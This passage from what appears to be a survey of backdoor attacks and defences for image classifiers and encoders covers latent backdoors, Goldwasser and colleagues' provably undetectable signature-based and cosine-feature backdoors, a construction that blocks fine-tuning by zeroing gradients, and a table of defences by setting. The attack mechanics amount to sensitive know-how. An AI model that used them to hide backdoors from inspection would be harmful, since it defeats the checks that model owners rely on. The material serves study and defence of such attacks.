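The detector also depends on the backdoor leaving traces in the last layer. In Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor attack, the attacker restores the original last layer before publishing the model. A pretrained encoder may be published without a classification layer, so the detector has nothing to scan until a victim adds one.

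### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the model. The proofs depend on standard but unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

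One type of backdoor works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check alongside the original network. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the network's answer. In a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the lowest bits of the 3,072 colour values could hold a signature of several hundred bits. Adding it would change each value by at most 1.

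Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. This holds if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as much of modern cryptography assumes. The guarantee covers only testing the classifier on inputs, so someone who inspects the weights might still notice the extra circuit added for the backdoor.

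The other main construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but makes gᵢ · k close to a whole number plus one half for every i. Adding k to an image then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(a + π) = −cos a, every term changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

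To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the planted vectors from random ones, which is as hard as certain lattice problems used in cryptography. But anyone who obtains an image with and without the trigger can easily copy the backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives k. The paper also has a version for one-layer networks with ReLU, a more common type of neuron. That version relies on a different hardness assumption.

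Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad for the image classifiers in use. Their stronger proof covers shallow networks whose first layer stays random, while a convolutional network or vision transformer learns all its layers. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. The attacker also has to be the trainer, or at least control the random numbers used in training. They think backdoors planted through poisoned data probably can't be undetectable in this sense, because filters such as spectral signatures can find them. The result therefore matters most for outsourced training and downloaded models. It doesn't contradict DFBScanner's detection rate, which applies to known attacks, not the worst possible one.

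Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can convert a network into a slightly larger one with the same outputs but a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. A careful owner would notice that training had no effect, but would then have to discard the model.

Two suggested defences don't require finding the backdoor. In outsourced training, the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The owner could also average the model's answers over many noisy copies of each image, which prevents any sufficiently small change from having much effect. Averaging fails if the trigger is larger than the noise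 allows for, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Liao and colleagues tested a simpler method, adding random noise once to each image, and found that it had only a limited effect on their trigger masks.

### Defences by setting

| Setting | What the defender can inspect | Methods that apply | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on a fixed dataset | All images and labels | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, ASSET, BaDLoss | Older filters miss faint clean-label triggers and fail against several attacks at once |
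| Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset | The fine-tuning set and the pretrained model | The same filters, especially ASSET; further training on trusted images | Poisoned images stand out less; filters may discard too much of a small dataset |
| Self-supervised pretraining | Unlabelled images | ASSET; adapted feature filters | The adapted filters found less than 26% of the poison on average |
| Updating on a stream | Images received so far and old checkpoints | Filters for single examples; dataset filters if the developer holds back updates; rollback | Single-example filters can't find shared patterns; poison may outnumber clean images in the target class |
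| Downloaded classifier | Weights and perhaps some trusted images | Neural Cleanse, pruning, clean fine-tuning, DFBScanner | Triggers that are large or vary between images; many target labels; backdoors that return after more training |
| Downloaded encoder | Weights, but no classification layer | Fine-tuning all layers on trusted images | No labels or last layer to scan; some backdoors activate during fine-tuning |
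| Outsourced training | The finished model and perhaps a proof of how the contractor trained it | Model tests; verified training with the customer's own random numbers | Some backdoors are provably undetectable in simple networks; proofs are costly |
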